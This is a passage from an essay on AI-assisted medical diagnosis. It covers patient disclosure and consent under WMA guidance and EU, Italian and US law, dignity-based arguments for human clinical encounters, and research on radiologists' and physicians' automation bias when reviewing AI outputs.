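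Radiologists disagree about whether patients must be told. In interviews with 18 radiologists for *From resistance to reliance*, 10 said patients should be informed and able to consent. Five saw no need if a radiologist reviews the result, and compared AI to the image processing that patients never hear about. The duty to disclose has more support among ethicists. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) argues against the duty but describes it as the received view.

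### What the World Medical Association grants

The WMA relies mainly on the doctor's review, but it also gives patients something on each of the four claims.

| Claim | What the WMA grants | What it means for the lung patient |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Patients should learn about AI's role "where possible" | The hospital should normally tell her about the software |
| To receive an explanation | Patients must have access to understandable explanations of how AI contributes to their care | She can ask what the software marked and what the radiologist made of it |
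| To refuse | Patients may refuse AI and request a human-only assessment "where feasible" | A hospital short of radiologists could turn her down |
| To contest | Patients may dispute AI recommendations they believe are wrong, and seek redress | She can challenge the result, though the statement does not say who would decide |

The WMA is firm about explanation and contestation, but it requires telling patients about the AI only "where possible". The requirement to tell patients should be the firmer one, because a patient cannot ask for an explanation of software she doesn't know about. Elsewhere in the statement, the WMA says without qualification that patients *must* be informed of AI's limitations and potential for error. The two passages are consistent only if clinicians normally tell patients and need a reason not to.

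The phrase "where feasible" is even vaguer. It could require a hospital to offer a human-only reading unless this is impossible, or it could let the hospital decline whenever the reading would be inconvenient. A hospital that took the right seriously would publish in advance which of its systems patients can refuse and how much longer the alternative takes.

The WMA allows "consent for governance", based on trust in the people and institutions that supervise a system, only when full technical understanding is impractical. This is nearly always the case with modern diagnostic software, so consent for governance could easily become the usual form of consent.

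Consent for governance is still reasonable, since patients already rely on doctors whose work they cannot judge. But whether their trust is *justified*, as the WMA requires, depends on things they can't see, such as whether the hospital tested the software on its own patients. Hospitals therefore have to do more under consent for governance than under ordinary consent. This form of consent also removes only the need for patients to understand the technology. They still need to know that the system is being used, because otherwise they cannot place trust in its supervision.

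### The law as it stands

Italy has gone furthest in requiring disclosure. According to Santangelo and colleagues, Article 7 of Law 132/2025 requires it whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care. On a strict reading, that includes software that only sets the order in which cases are handled.

The EU's AI Act gives patients less than its reputation suggests. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires that people be able to tell when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This covers a chatbot that asks the lung patient about her cough, but not software that marks her scan, because she never interacts with it.

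Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of AI's role in decisions that seriously affect them, but only for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The list includes emergency patient triage, but most diagnostic software falls outside Article 86 because it usually counts as high-risk for being a medical device instead. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main duties for the listed systems to 2 December 2027, and it is unclear how useful the right is before then. The General Data Protection Regulation adds a right to contest automated decisions, but not if a radiologist really makes the diagnosis.

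In the United States, two Texas laws apply to AI-assisted diagnosis. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis but must review the resulting records and tell patients that they use it. A broader AI law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to make this disclosure by the date they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

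When generative AI writes a message to a patient about their health, California's AB 3030 requires the message to include a notice that AI wrote it and instructions for reaching a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. California thus treats human review as a substitute for disclosure, while Texas requires both.

None of these provisions expressly entitles the lung patient to have a radiologist read her scan without the software.

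### What patients say they want

Briody, Singh and colleagues report in *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology* that 96% of patients in a voluntary survey at one centre wanted to know if AI was used to interpret their images. About 53% preferred written consent and 34% verbal consent. The 96% figure may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI may care about it more than most, and ticking "yes" takes no effort. But the true figure could be much lower and still be a majority.

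Few patients would ask about AI themselves. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a 2026 survey of patients in a US safety-net system, which serves many people on low incomes. Only 43% of the 313 respondents had heard of AI being used to diagnose disease. The response rate was 5%, so the true figure could be quite different. But if it is roughly right, a rule that protects only patients who ask about AI would miss most patients.

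Patients' views vary more in longer conversations. One patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he would never ask about. Another wanted to know if AI had influenced his physician's opinion. *Montgomery* allows for these differences because its test covers what the particular patient cares about, and it lets patients decline to hear about risks. Asking is the simplest way for a doctor to find out what a patient wants to know.

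Disclosure may also weaken patients' trust in their doctors. In a randomised US survey experiment from 2025, *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, people trusted a doctor less and were less inclined to seek help after reading that the doctor used AI. The effect held across age, gender, education and political party. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI.

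Both courts rejected the argument, made by Dr Spence and by Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician, that doctors may withhold information to avoid frightening patients away from good care. A hospital might use the same argument to justify not telling patients about AI. If knowing about AI changes what patients would do, that is some evidence that it matters to them. The evidence is not conclusive, because legal tests refer to a *reasonable* patient and some of the distrust may be mistaken. The experiment also measured reactions to an imagined doctor. Cohen points out that patients' views depend partly on how common they believe AI to be, which depends on whether doctors disclose it. Patients may find a notice about AI unremarkable in five years, even if it sounds alarming today.

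### A disclosure for the lung patient

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a layered disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. It starts with one sentence, followed by a 30-second "AI Fact Label" and a fuller account for anyone who wants it. Staff then ask the patient to explain in her own words what the AI adds and what its limits are. She can choose a human-only review without penalty.

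For the woman with the cough, the sentence might be:

> Software will help our radiologist look for lung nodules on your scan, and the radiologist will write the report.

The fact label can use the earlier example in which 10% of the patients scanned have cancer:

> The software looks for lung nodules and cannot rule out other illnesses. It misses about 10 of every 100 cancers. About a third of the people it flags do not have cancer. It is less reliable in people over 75. A radiologist will examine your whole scan, whether or not the software marks anything. You can ask for a reading without the software. This may take longer, and the radiologist may be more likely to miss something.

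The fuller account, behind a link, would give the product's name and version, its regulatory status, the hospital's own test results and the name of any company that receives the scan. It would also explain how to ask for a second reading. Most patients won't open it, but a journalist, a patients' group or a lawyer might, which gives the hospital a reason to keep it accurate.

All this happens before the scan, when she has no result and little reason to pay attention. Disclosure is more useful afterwards. Her family doctor could say, "The software marked a small spot in your right lung. The radiologist has checked it and agrees that it needs a closer look." If the radiologist disagrees with the software, the doctor should tell her both assessments, "The software rated the spot as suspicious, but the radiologist thinks it is probably an old scar and suggests another scan in three months."

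Such honesty carries a risk that patients will lose confidence in a radiologist when the AI's interpretation differs from hers, a concern raised in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025). A brief explanation of why she disagrees would probably help, and if she cannot give one, the patient has a good reason to want a second opinion.

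### Unread notices

Patients might come to click through AI notices as they do cookie banners. A hospital that scans 200 people a day would spend between 3 hours 20 minutes and 5 hours a day on a disclosure of 60 to 90 seconds per patient. That time pressure is likely to reduce the conversation to a line on a form that patients sign with all the others. Physicians in the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried about overwhelming patients and adding paperwork. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture.

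Mello and colleagues say hospitals should consider, among other things, whether patients can act on the information. *Consent All the Way Down*, a Stanford Law School critique of their framework, suggests that patients might opt out or behave differently. For example, a daughter who knows that AI summarized her mother's nursing notes may check the summary for mistakes. The critique questions how far patients can exercise this kind of agency.

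Radiology patients can't check the scan themselves. But a patient who knows that software misses about 1 cancer in 10, and that radiologists miss some too, has a reason to go back if her cough persists after a clear result. This is an argument for notices that include advice on what to do, and for giving them only when the patient has something to decide. There is little evidence either way. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* (Mihut, Cristache and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 sources on dental AI consistently emphasised disclosure but offered little evidence on how it affects patients.

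A signed notice could even make matters worse if hospitals used it as a defence. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* gives the example of software built into medical records that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Patients and clinicians normally cannot opt out of it, and telling patients about it does not lower the standard of accuracy it must meet.

### What refusal costs the patient

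Patients who refuse AI may receive worse care. In the earlier example, a radiologist working alone missed 20 of 100 cancers, while she and the software together missed 2, or 6 if both tended to miss the same faint tumours. If all 100 patients had refused the software, she would have missed 14 to 18 more cancers. These figures assume the radiologist accepts every correct flag, so the real difference may be smaller.

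Refusing can also mean waiting longer. In the earlier backlog example, if a patient opted out of the sorting, her scan would probably join the unflagged ones. If she had a cancer that the software would have flagged, she would wait about 10 days longer. Even if the hospital promises not to penalise her, it can't promise that the slower route is just as good. Santangelo and colleagues say doctors should respect a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care. A department with too few radiologists may be unable to meet that condition.

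None of this rules out a right to refuse. Competent adults may refuse surgery that would save their lives, so surely they may also refuse diagnostic software. Some will have good reasons, for instance if nobody has tested the software on people like them. But they need to know first what they would give up by refusing, which is why the label above includes this information.

The right to refuse is most valuable, and easiest to grant, when software closes cases by itself. Refusing then gets the patient a human reading they would not otherwise have. If 5% of women in a screening programme of 10,000 refused, radiologists would have to read at most 500 extra mammograms, far fewer than if they read them all. A patient gains much less by refusing software that only double-checks a radiologist's reading. As software improves, doctors may also have to tell patients when they are not using it. Shaw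 and colleagues suggest that patients should perhaps be told if AI could have provided better care than the hospital is giving them without it.

### When nobody can choose

A man arrives at the emergency department unconscious, with a suspected brain bleed. Triage software moves his scan to the front of the queue within minutes. He cannot consent to this, and waiting until he could would cause the delay the software is meant to prevent. The D.C. Circuit and the UK Supreme Court both excuse doctors from consulting a patient who urgently needs treatment and cannot decide.

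Li and colleagues propose "deferred consent" for emergencies, which staff would document and complete as soon as possible. The name is misleading, because the patient would only be notified after the software had been used, when it would be too late to agree or refuse.

Consent for governance suits this case better than any other. The patient depends entirely on decisions that other people made beforehand, such as which product to buy and how long an unflagged scan may wait. A hospital could include patients on the committee that makes those decisions. Once he recovers, he can still ask what the software did and contest the result, if the hospital kept a record of it.

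## The view that diagnosis must remain a human encounter

The unconscious man with a suspected brain bleed cannot consent to anything, but staff can still treat him badly, even if they keep his scan confidential. They might leave him half-dressed in a corridor or joke about him as if he weren't there. People who hold a fifth view call this a failure of dignity, and they worry that AI will make diagnosis less dignified for patients who are awake. Most of them are happy for software to help find a disease, but they want a person to listen to the patient, work out with her what the finding means for her life, and tell her if the news is grave.

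### What dignity adds to consent and privacy

In this debate, dignity covers at least four things that the woman with the cough could ask for:

- to be treated as a person and not a data point, so that her doctors take account of the husband she looks after and do not act on a risk score alone
- to be heard when she describes her symptoms and what worries her
- to learn grave news from someone who can respond to her
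- not to be exposed, through her body or her images, to people who have no need to see them.

A hospital can handle one part of diagnosis well and neglect another. A doctor may ask a patient about her life with great care, then let her learn of a probable tumour from an automated message while she is queuing in a supermarket. If she had agreed to the software and to electronic results, nobody would have broken a rule on consent or privacy.

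Listening to the patient matters partly because a clinician with many measurements may not notice that something important is missing. The Council of Europe points out that the patient then loses some control over how clinicians understand her condition.

In *Dignity Is a Useless Concept*, a 2003 editorial in the BMJ, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity are either slogans or vague restatements of respect for persons. By respect for persons she meant obtaining consent, protecting confidentiality, and avoiding discrimination and abuse. If the supermarket message was wrong, we should be able to explain why in those terms, perhaps because nobody asked the patient how she wanted to be told.

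This explanation is less convincing for the unconscious man, whom nobody could ask, although Macklin could call the jokes abusive. The philosopher Suzy Killmister replied in 2010 by defining dignity as the capacity to live by one's own standards. That would explain why staff wrong a modest man by leaving him uncovered, even if he never finds out. Consent forms are unlikely to protect such standards, because few people would think to write them down. Still, Macklin is right that the word "dignity" alone settles very little. Anyone who says an AI system violates dignity should be able to say which of the four things the patient has lost.

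### The argument from the purpose of medicine

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue for the human encounter from the *internal morality of medicine*. This idea, which they take from the physician Edmund Pellegrino and the philosopher David Thomasma, is that doctors have duties that follow from what medicine is for, namely the good of the sick person. The argument runs roughly as follows:

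1. Illness makes people dependent, and clinicians publicly commit themselves to using their knowledge for the patient's good.
2. To keep that commitment, a clinician must ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what *should* be done for this patient. The final answer joins medical knowledge with the patient's values.
3. Only a moral agent can take responsibility for that answer, and software is not a moral agent.
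4. The clinician and the patient have to reach the answer in a face-to-face dialogue.
5. Checking an algorithm's output is therefore not enough.

Proponents of this view want more than a physician in the loop, who could follow the World Medical Association's rule on reviewing outputs without ever speaking to the patient. They want *meaningful human control*, a term from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person who understands the system and its moral significance must be answerable for what it does. In care, this means a clinician must have the knowledge, time and authority to judge whether an output suits the patient.

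The ethicist Robert Veatch disputed this starting point in 2001, arguing that medicine has no morality of its own because people bring their ideas of a good outcome to it from outside. But the argument can hold without an internal morality, because a doctor who has promised to help a patient has a duty to her wherever that duty comes from.

The claim about values is only partly right. Whether the nodule is cancer does not depend on what the patient cares about, and Pellegrino himself asks what is wrong separately from what should be done. The argument therefore doesn't show that a human must read the scan. But values enter before the biopsy decision, when the company sets the threshold for marking a spot. One patient may dread a missed cancer and another a collapsed lung from the biopsy, yet the software uses the same threshold for both. A clinician who simply repeats the word "suspicious"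 is also passing on the company's choice of threshold.

The argument about responsibility is convincing, for the same reasons that support physician review. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also claim that AI cannot recognise when to suspend a protocol to protect a patient's dignity. This is a claim about ability that researchers could test. A language model given information about the husband with dementia can suggest arranging care for him before the biopsy. The premise is safer if it rests instead on the model's inability to promise to see the patient through what follows.

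The face-to-face requirement draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that seeing the face of a suffering person places others under an obligation they cannot refuse. If the requirement means that whoever reads a scan must meet the patient, most radiology did not satisfy it even before AI. A more plausible requirement is that at least one clinician meets the patient and can question the result.

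The conclusion is partly a criticism of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose rules on human oversight don't mention the patient's values. That is fair if Article 14 is considered on its own, but doctors have other legal duties. In the UK, *Montgomery* already requires them to discuss the options with the patient.

The proposal is most useful where it deals with working conditions. It would forbid "forced automation", including workflows that move on automatically when a radiologist accepts a finding but require a justification when she rejects it. In the example of 10,000 scans, the software raised 495 false alarms. If each rejection took an extra minute of typing, a radiologist who rejected them all would spend over eight hours typing justifications. She could still override the software, as Article 14 requires, but the extra work would give her a strong reason not to.

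The proposal also requires that clinicians can understand an output's limits, that patients know about the AI, and that clinical judgement takes priority. Finally, clinicians, not patients, would choose the diagnostic tools, and a patient's right to refuse treatment would not extend to refusing AI. The proposal is based on the patient's dignity, yet it gives patients less say over the software than the World Medical Association does. Its reason is that doctors cannot answer for a diagnosis if someone else has taken away the tools they need. That might justify a doctor in declining to give an opinion without the software, but not in using it on an unwilling patient.

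### The Vatican's position

The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. The Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), describes health professionals as "guardians and servants of human life" who take part in God's healing work. The Church welcomes AI that assists with diagnosis or brings good care to isolated people, but objects to AI that replaces the relationship between patient and clinician, which could worsen the loneliness that often comes with illness. On this view, AI may simulate empathy, but real empathy requires one person to grasp what another is living through, including the meaning of their silences.

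The note says that decisions about treatment "must always remain with the human person". Under this rule, a machine could apparently still read a scan, and the autonomous eye test might be allowed too, since a specialist still decides on any treatment. A chatbot that diagnosed cancer and decided on the chemotherapy would clearly break the rule. So would a hospital that let software choose whom to treat, and the Vatican especially condemns such choices when they are based mainly on cost or efficiency.

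In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2025) told a congress on AI and medicine that each person has dignity simply because he or she exists and is loved by God. On this view, nobody can lose it through dementia or a coma. This gives a clearer account of what staff owe an unconscious patient than a theory that bases dignity on choice, but only for those who accept the theology. Leo XIV added that medical work is never merely solving a problem, since it also requires the ability to communicate and be close to others.

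Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, was published in May 2026. An article in Catholic Health World (2026) says it mentions healthcare only briefly, a couple of times, so Catholic ethicists are working out the implications themselves. Becket Gremmels of the hospital group CommonSpirit Health draws on its section on war, which reserves life-and-death decisions for humans. Daniel Daly, who directs a centre for Catholic health ethics, told Gina Christian in *Pope Leo encyclical on AI shows need for humanity in healthcare* that doctors must apply medical knowledge with prudence, a virtue AI lacks.

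### Reading a cancer result alone

Liz Salmi has lived with a slow-growing malignant brain tumour for more than a decade. *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) reproduces one of her scan results, which describes a new bright spot beside her surgery site as "suspicious for tumor progression". Salmi would prefer to hear such news from her oncologist in person, but not if it meant waiting another 24 hours.

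Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 people at four US academic medical centres. About 96% wanted results on the patient portal, the hospital's website for patients, as soon as they were ready, even if no clinician had reviewed them. Among those with abnormal results, 95% wanted the same. Reading the result made 17.5% of people with abnormal imaging more worried, compared with 5.8% of those with normal imaging.

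These figures are weak evidence about cancer, because a "not normal" result could be a harmless cyst, and the category also included people who did not know their result. Only 19% of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of those who replied had a university degree. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) reports a more representative national survey from 2024, in which 58% of patients had seen results before hearing from a clinician. Of these, 66% said they understood the results well, compared with 53% of those with the least digital skill.

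Interviews show that patients react differently to reading abnormal results on their own. A woman described in *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* saw an abnormal result at a weekend and believed she had cancer until her doctor reassured her on the next working day. A patient with a rare blood cancer, quoted in *Implications of Patient Portal Transparency in Oncology*, was glad to have learned of it "in the privacy of my home where it's quiet". None of the 35 patients in that study expressed shock or extreme distress, although 19 had seen results before speaking to anyone.

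The case of the patient with blood cancer is a difficulty for the view that a person must always break grave news. Some people would rather cry, or read for an hour, before they talk to a doctor. Defenders of this view can reply that dignity requires someone who can respond to the patient, even if that person isn't the first to tell her. The problem for the woman at the weekend was that she could reach nobody for two days.

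Ross and colleagues similarly distinguish the distress of serious news, which nothing can remove, from the distress of not knowing what a phrase means or when anyone will call, which a clinician can reduce. They suggest that the clinician have a short conversation with the patient when ordering the test. The clinician tells the patient that she may see the result first, that she can look or wait, and where she can read about it. The clinician then describes the best and worst cases, explains how the team would contact her in each, and invites questions. The woman with the cough might hear that the worst likely finding is a spot that needs a biopsy, and that her doctor would phone by the following afternoon.

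This approach is sensible but unproven. Steitz and colleagues found no clear link between counselling before a test and less worry, although they asked only whether someone had explained the reason for the test. The choice it offers is also uncommon. In the national survey, only 28% of patients recalled being able to decide whether to receive results before a clinician could discuss them. Some Dutch patients in *Patient discourses on real-time access to test results via hospital portals* wanted results only after the consultation, partly to avoid the stress of deciding whether to look.

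If a patient pastes her medical report into a chatbot, it can immediately explain terms such as "nodule" and answer as many questions as she likes, which may help her understand the wording. But an ordinary chatbot has no information about when her doctor will call and cannot book a biopsy. If it tells her that she probably has cancer, her clinicians may not know that she has heard this.

### Empathy from software

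Software can nevertheless sound kinder than a doctor. In a 2023 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, John Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 patient questions that verified physicians had already answered on a public Reddit forum. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 79% of evaluations and rated 45% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the physicians'.

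The physicians were volunteers typing short replies to strangers, averaging 52 words against the chatbot's 211. The evaluators were co-authors of the study, and no patients rated the replies. The study is therefore poor evidence about how a doctor who knows the woman with the cough would tell her about a tumour. It is better evidence that a caring tone does not require a person. Chatbots have also improved a great deal since the researchers collected the answers in 2022.

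Omeljančiuk and colleagues fear that such messages create an illusion of trust, because the patient confides in something that has no obligations to her. A message can still calm her at midnight whether or not its author feels anything, but she also needs someone who will notice if she misses the biopsy. A doctor could use software to draft a kinder message and then phone her, as long as she isn't misled about who wrote the message.

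### Delay and hurried care

Late diagnosis also harms patients, and some would wait a long time if everyone had to talk to a clinician before seeing a result. *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* describes clinics where doctors decided when to release imaging reports. They released 53% on the day the report was ready but held 11% for two weeks or more. *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use* reports that many people in a low-income community said waiting for the clinician was worse than getting the result. Defenders of the human encounter can accept immediate release, and even software that reads scans alone, if a clinician promptly contacts anyone with a serious finding. They have less to offer a patient whose cancer the software misses, because nobody would know to contact her.

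Hurried clinicians often fall short of the ideal. In a 2018 study of 112 recorded consultations, Naykky Singh Ospina and colleagues found that clinicians asked what the patient wanted to discuss in only 36% of them. When they did ask, they interrupted two-thirds of the patients, typically after 11 seconds. Software sometimes does better at explaining. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews a few trials in which software helped patients prepare for procedures. Patients awaiting knee replacements who used it were less anxious afterwards, scoring 10.5 on an anxiety scale compared with 12.8 for those who did not. Preparing for a planned operation is much easier than hearing about cancer, but these results count against the idea that only a human conversation can serve a patient well.

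The usual reply is that a standard doesn't become wrong because busy people fail to meet it. That is true, but it helps patients only if the hospital also provides the time. The time needed may be manageable if clinicians concentrate on serious results. If a hospital scans 200 people a day and 10 have grave findings, a 15-minute call to each of those 10 takes two and a half hours. Software that shortens other work could free that time, or managers could use it to book more scans. The Council of Europe warns that places already short of clinicians may get chatbots in place of face-to-face care. The patients who now wait longest to see a doctor would then be the most likely to learn from a machine that they have cancer.

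## Does human review catch the machine's errors?

Most of these views involve an assumption about how radiologists respond when the software is wrong. The medical associations expect them to notice the error, while supporters of autonomous systems suspect that they often won't. If reviewers usually accept wrong outputs, a doctor's signature doesn't give the patient the protection it implies.

### What deference costs

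In the earlier example of 100 cancers, the software misses 10 and a radiologist working alone misses 20. Together they miss only 2, if their mistakes are independent and she accepts every correct flag the software raises.

If she accepts the software's result without checking on 80% of the 10 cancers it wrongly clears, she misses 8. She reads the other 2 scans properly but still misses a fifth of the cancers on them, or 0.4 on average, so she and the software together miss an average of 8.4.

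| How often she defers when the software wrongly clears a cancer | Cancers the pair misses, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 2 |
| 40% of the time | 5.2 |
| 80% of the time | 8.4 |
| Always | 10 |

Even in the bottom row, patients are better off than with a radiologist working alone, who misses 20 cancers, so deference is a poor argument against using the software. It does give good reason not to count the review as a safeguard. At 80% deference, the radiologist catches 1.6 of the cancers the software misses instead of 8, and spends nearly as much time on the review.

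### Wrong advice about images

The best-known experiment on this kind of deference, or automation bias, is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

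Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The gap between radiologists' scores with correct and incorrect suggestions overstates the harm of incorrect ones, because some radiologists scored higher with correct suggestions than they would have with none. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Still, very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with incorrect suggestions, so seniority is not much of a safeguard.

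A smaller eye-tracking study comes closer to measuring the deference in the table. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to Sánchez. The same drop would occur if readers deferred to the AI on about 45% of those cancers and read the rest as they would alone. At these rates, readers would miss about 6 of the software's 10 missed cancers in the example, instead of about 3. The estimate is rough because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

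False alarms can also mislead human reviewers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst and cause a brain bleed. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

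Experience fully protected readers from the AI's errors in that study, but only partly in the mammography experiment. This may be because some of the AI's false aneurysms were harmless anatomical variations that an expert recognises on sight, whereas assigning a BI-RADS category takes more judgement. The difference could also be due to chance, since each group had only three readers.

People also defer to advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as an AI's or a human expert's. Replacing the software with a senior colleague would not remove the problem if the radiologist saw the colleague's opinion before forming her own.

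*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. It also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. A radiologist will therefore tend to defer most where her review is weakest, for instance when the AI gives a risk score for a scan that looks normal to her.

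### Advice from language models

When a language model gives a wrong answer, it also gives fluent reasons for it, unlike software that only marks a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

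Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set containing errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group's recommendations contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 percentage points. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

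The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but wrong advice still misled doctors who had recently studied how to evaluate AI output. That matters for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians on difficult written cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The paper suggests that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but it did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors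 could lose more diagnostic accuracy by wrongly overruling stronger systems such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO.

Together, the two trials suggest that the reviewer's task is very hard. She has to reject the model's bad answers and accept its good ones, and checking an answer to an open question takes much the same reasoning as finding one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped doctors more with detection, where a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot, than with open-ended diagnosis.

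*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. Researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A computer classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. The trial does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, because the researchers did not plant errors.

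### Explanations as an aid to reviewers

The World Medical Association wants fuller explanations of AI outputs when the stakes are higher, in the hope that a radiologist who can see how the software reached a result will notice when the result is wrong.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, giving 2,020 assessments in all. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

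| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step format, and the researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column does not really support that. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, much like those who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning seem to have done better largely because they accepted more correct answers, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often in this format.

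Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step format still performed best. When they kept only the cases on which all the formats were right or all were wrong, it had no significant advantage. However, this restriction also removed the cases where the advice could make the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning is probably worth having, but this experiment is weak evidence that it helps a reviewer reject a bad output.

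The list of five diagnoses did worst. Doctors routinely list alternatives to keep an open mind, yet when the first answer on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists gave that same answer in most cases. Some may have reached it independently, since the researchers counted any match, and GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats. But these two factors alone can't easily explain a gap of 30 points or more. Perhaps a list feels thorough, so radiologists stop looking for diagnoses that aren't on it.

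Image software usually provides a different kind of explanation, such as a coloured map of the areas that influenced its result. Sánchez points out that these explanations are approximations computed afterwards by another program, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. They may make a radiologist more confident without making her better at telling correct results from incorrect ones.

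### The Swedish mammography trial

The experiments described so far planted errors or chose difficult cases. To learn whether patients benefit when radiologists work with AI, researchers have to follow real patients. The best such study is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

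In the AI group, the software scored every examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. If one examination in ten scored 10, 100 examinations needed 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. In the trial's interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the reduction was 44%.

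The AI-supported radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not bring noticeably more false alarms. *Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% fewer and 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the AI group narrowly passed the test of being no worse.

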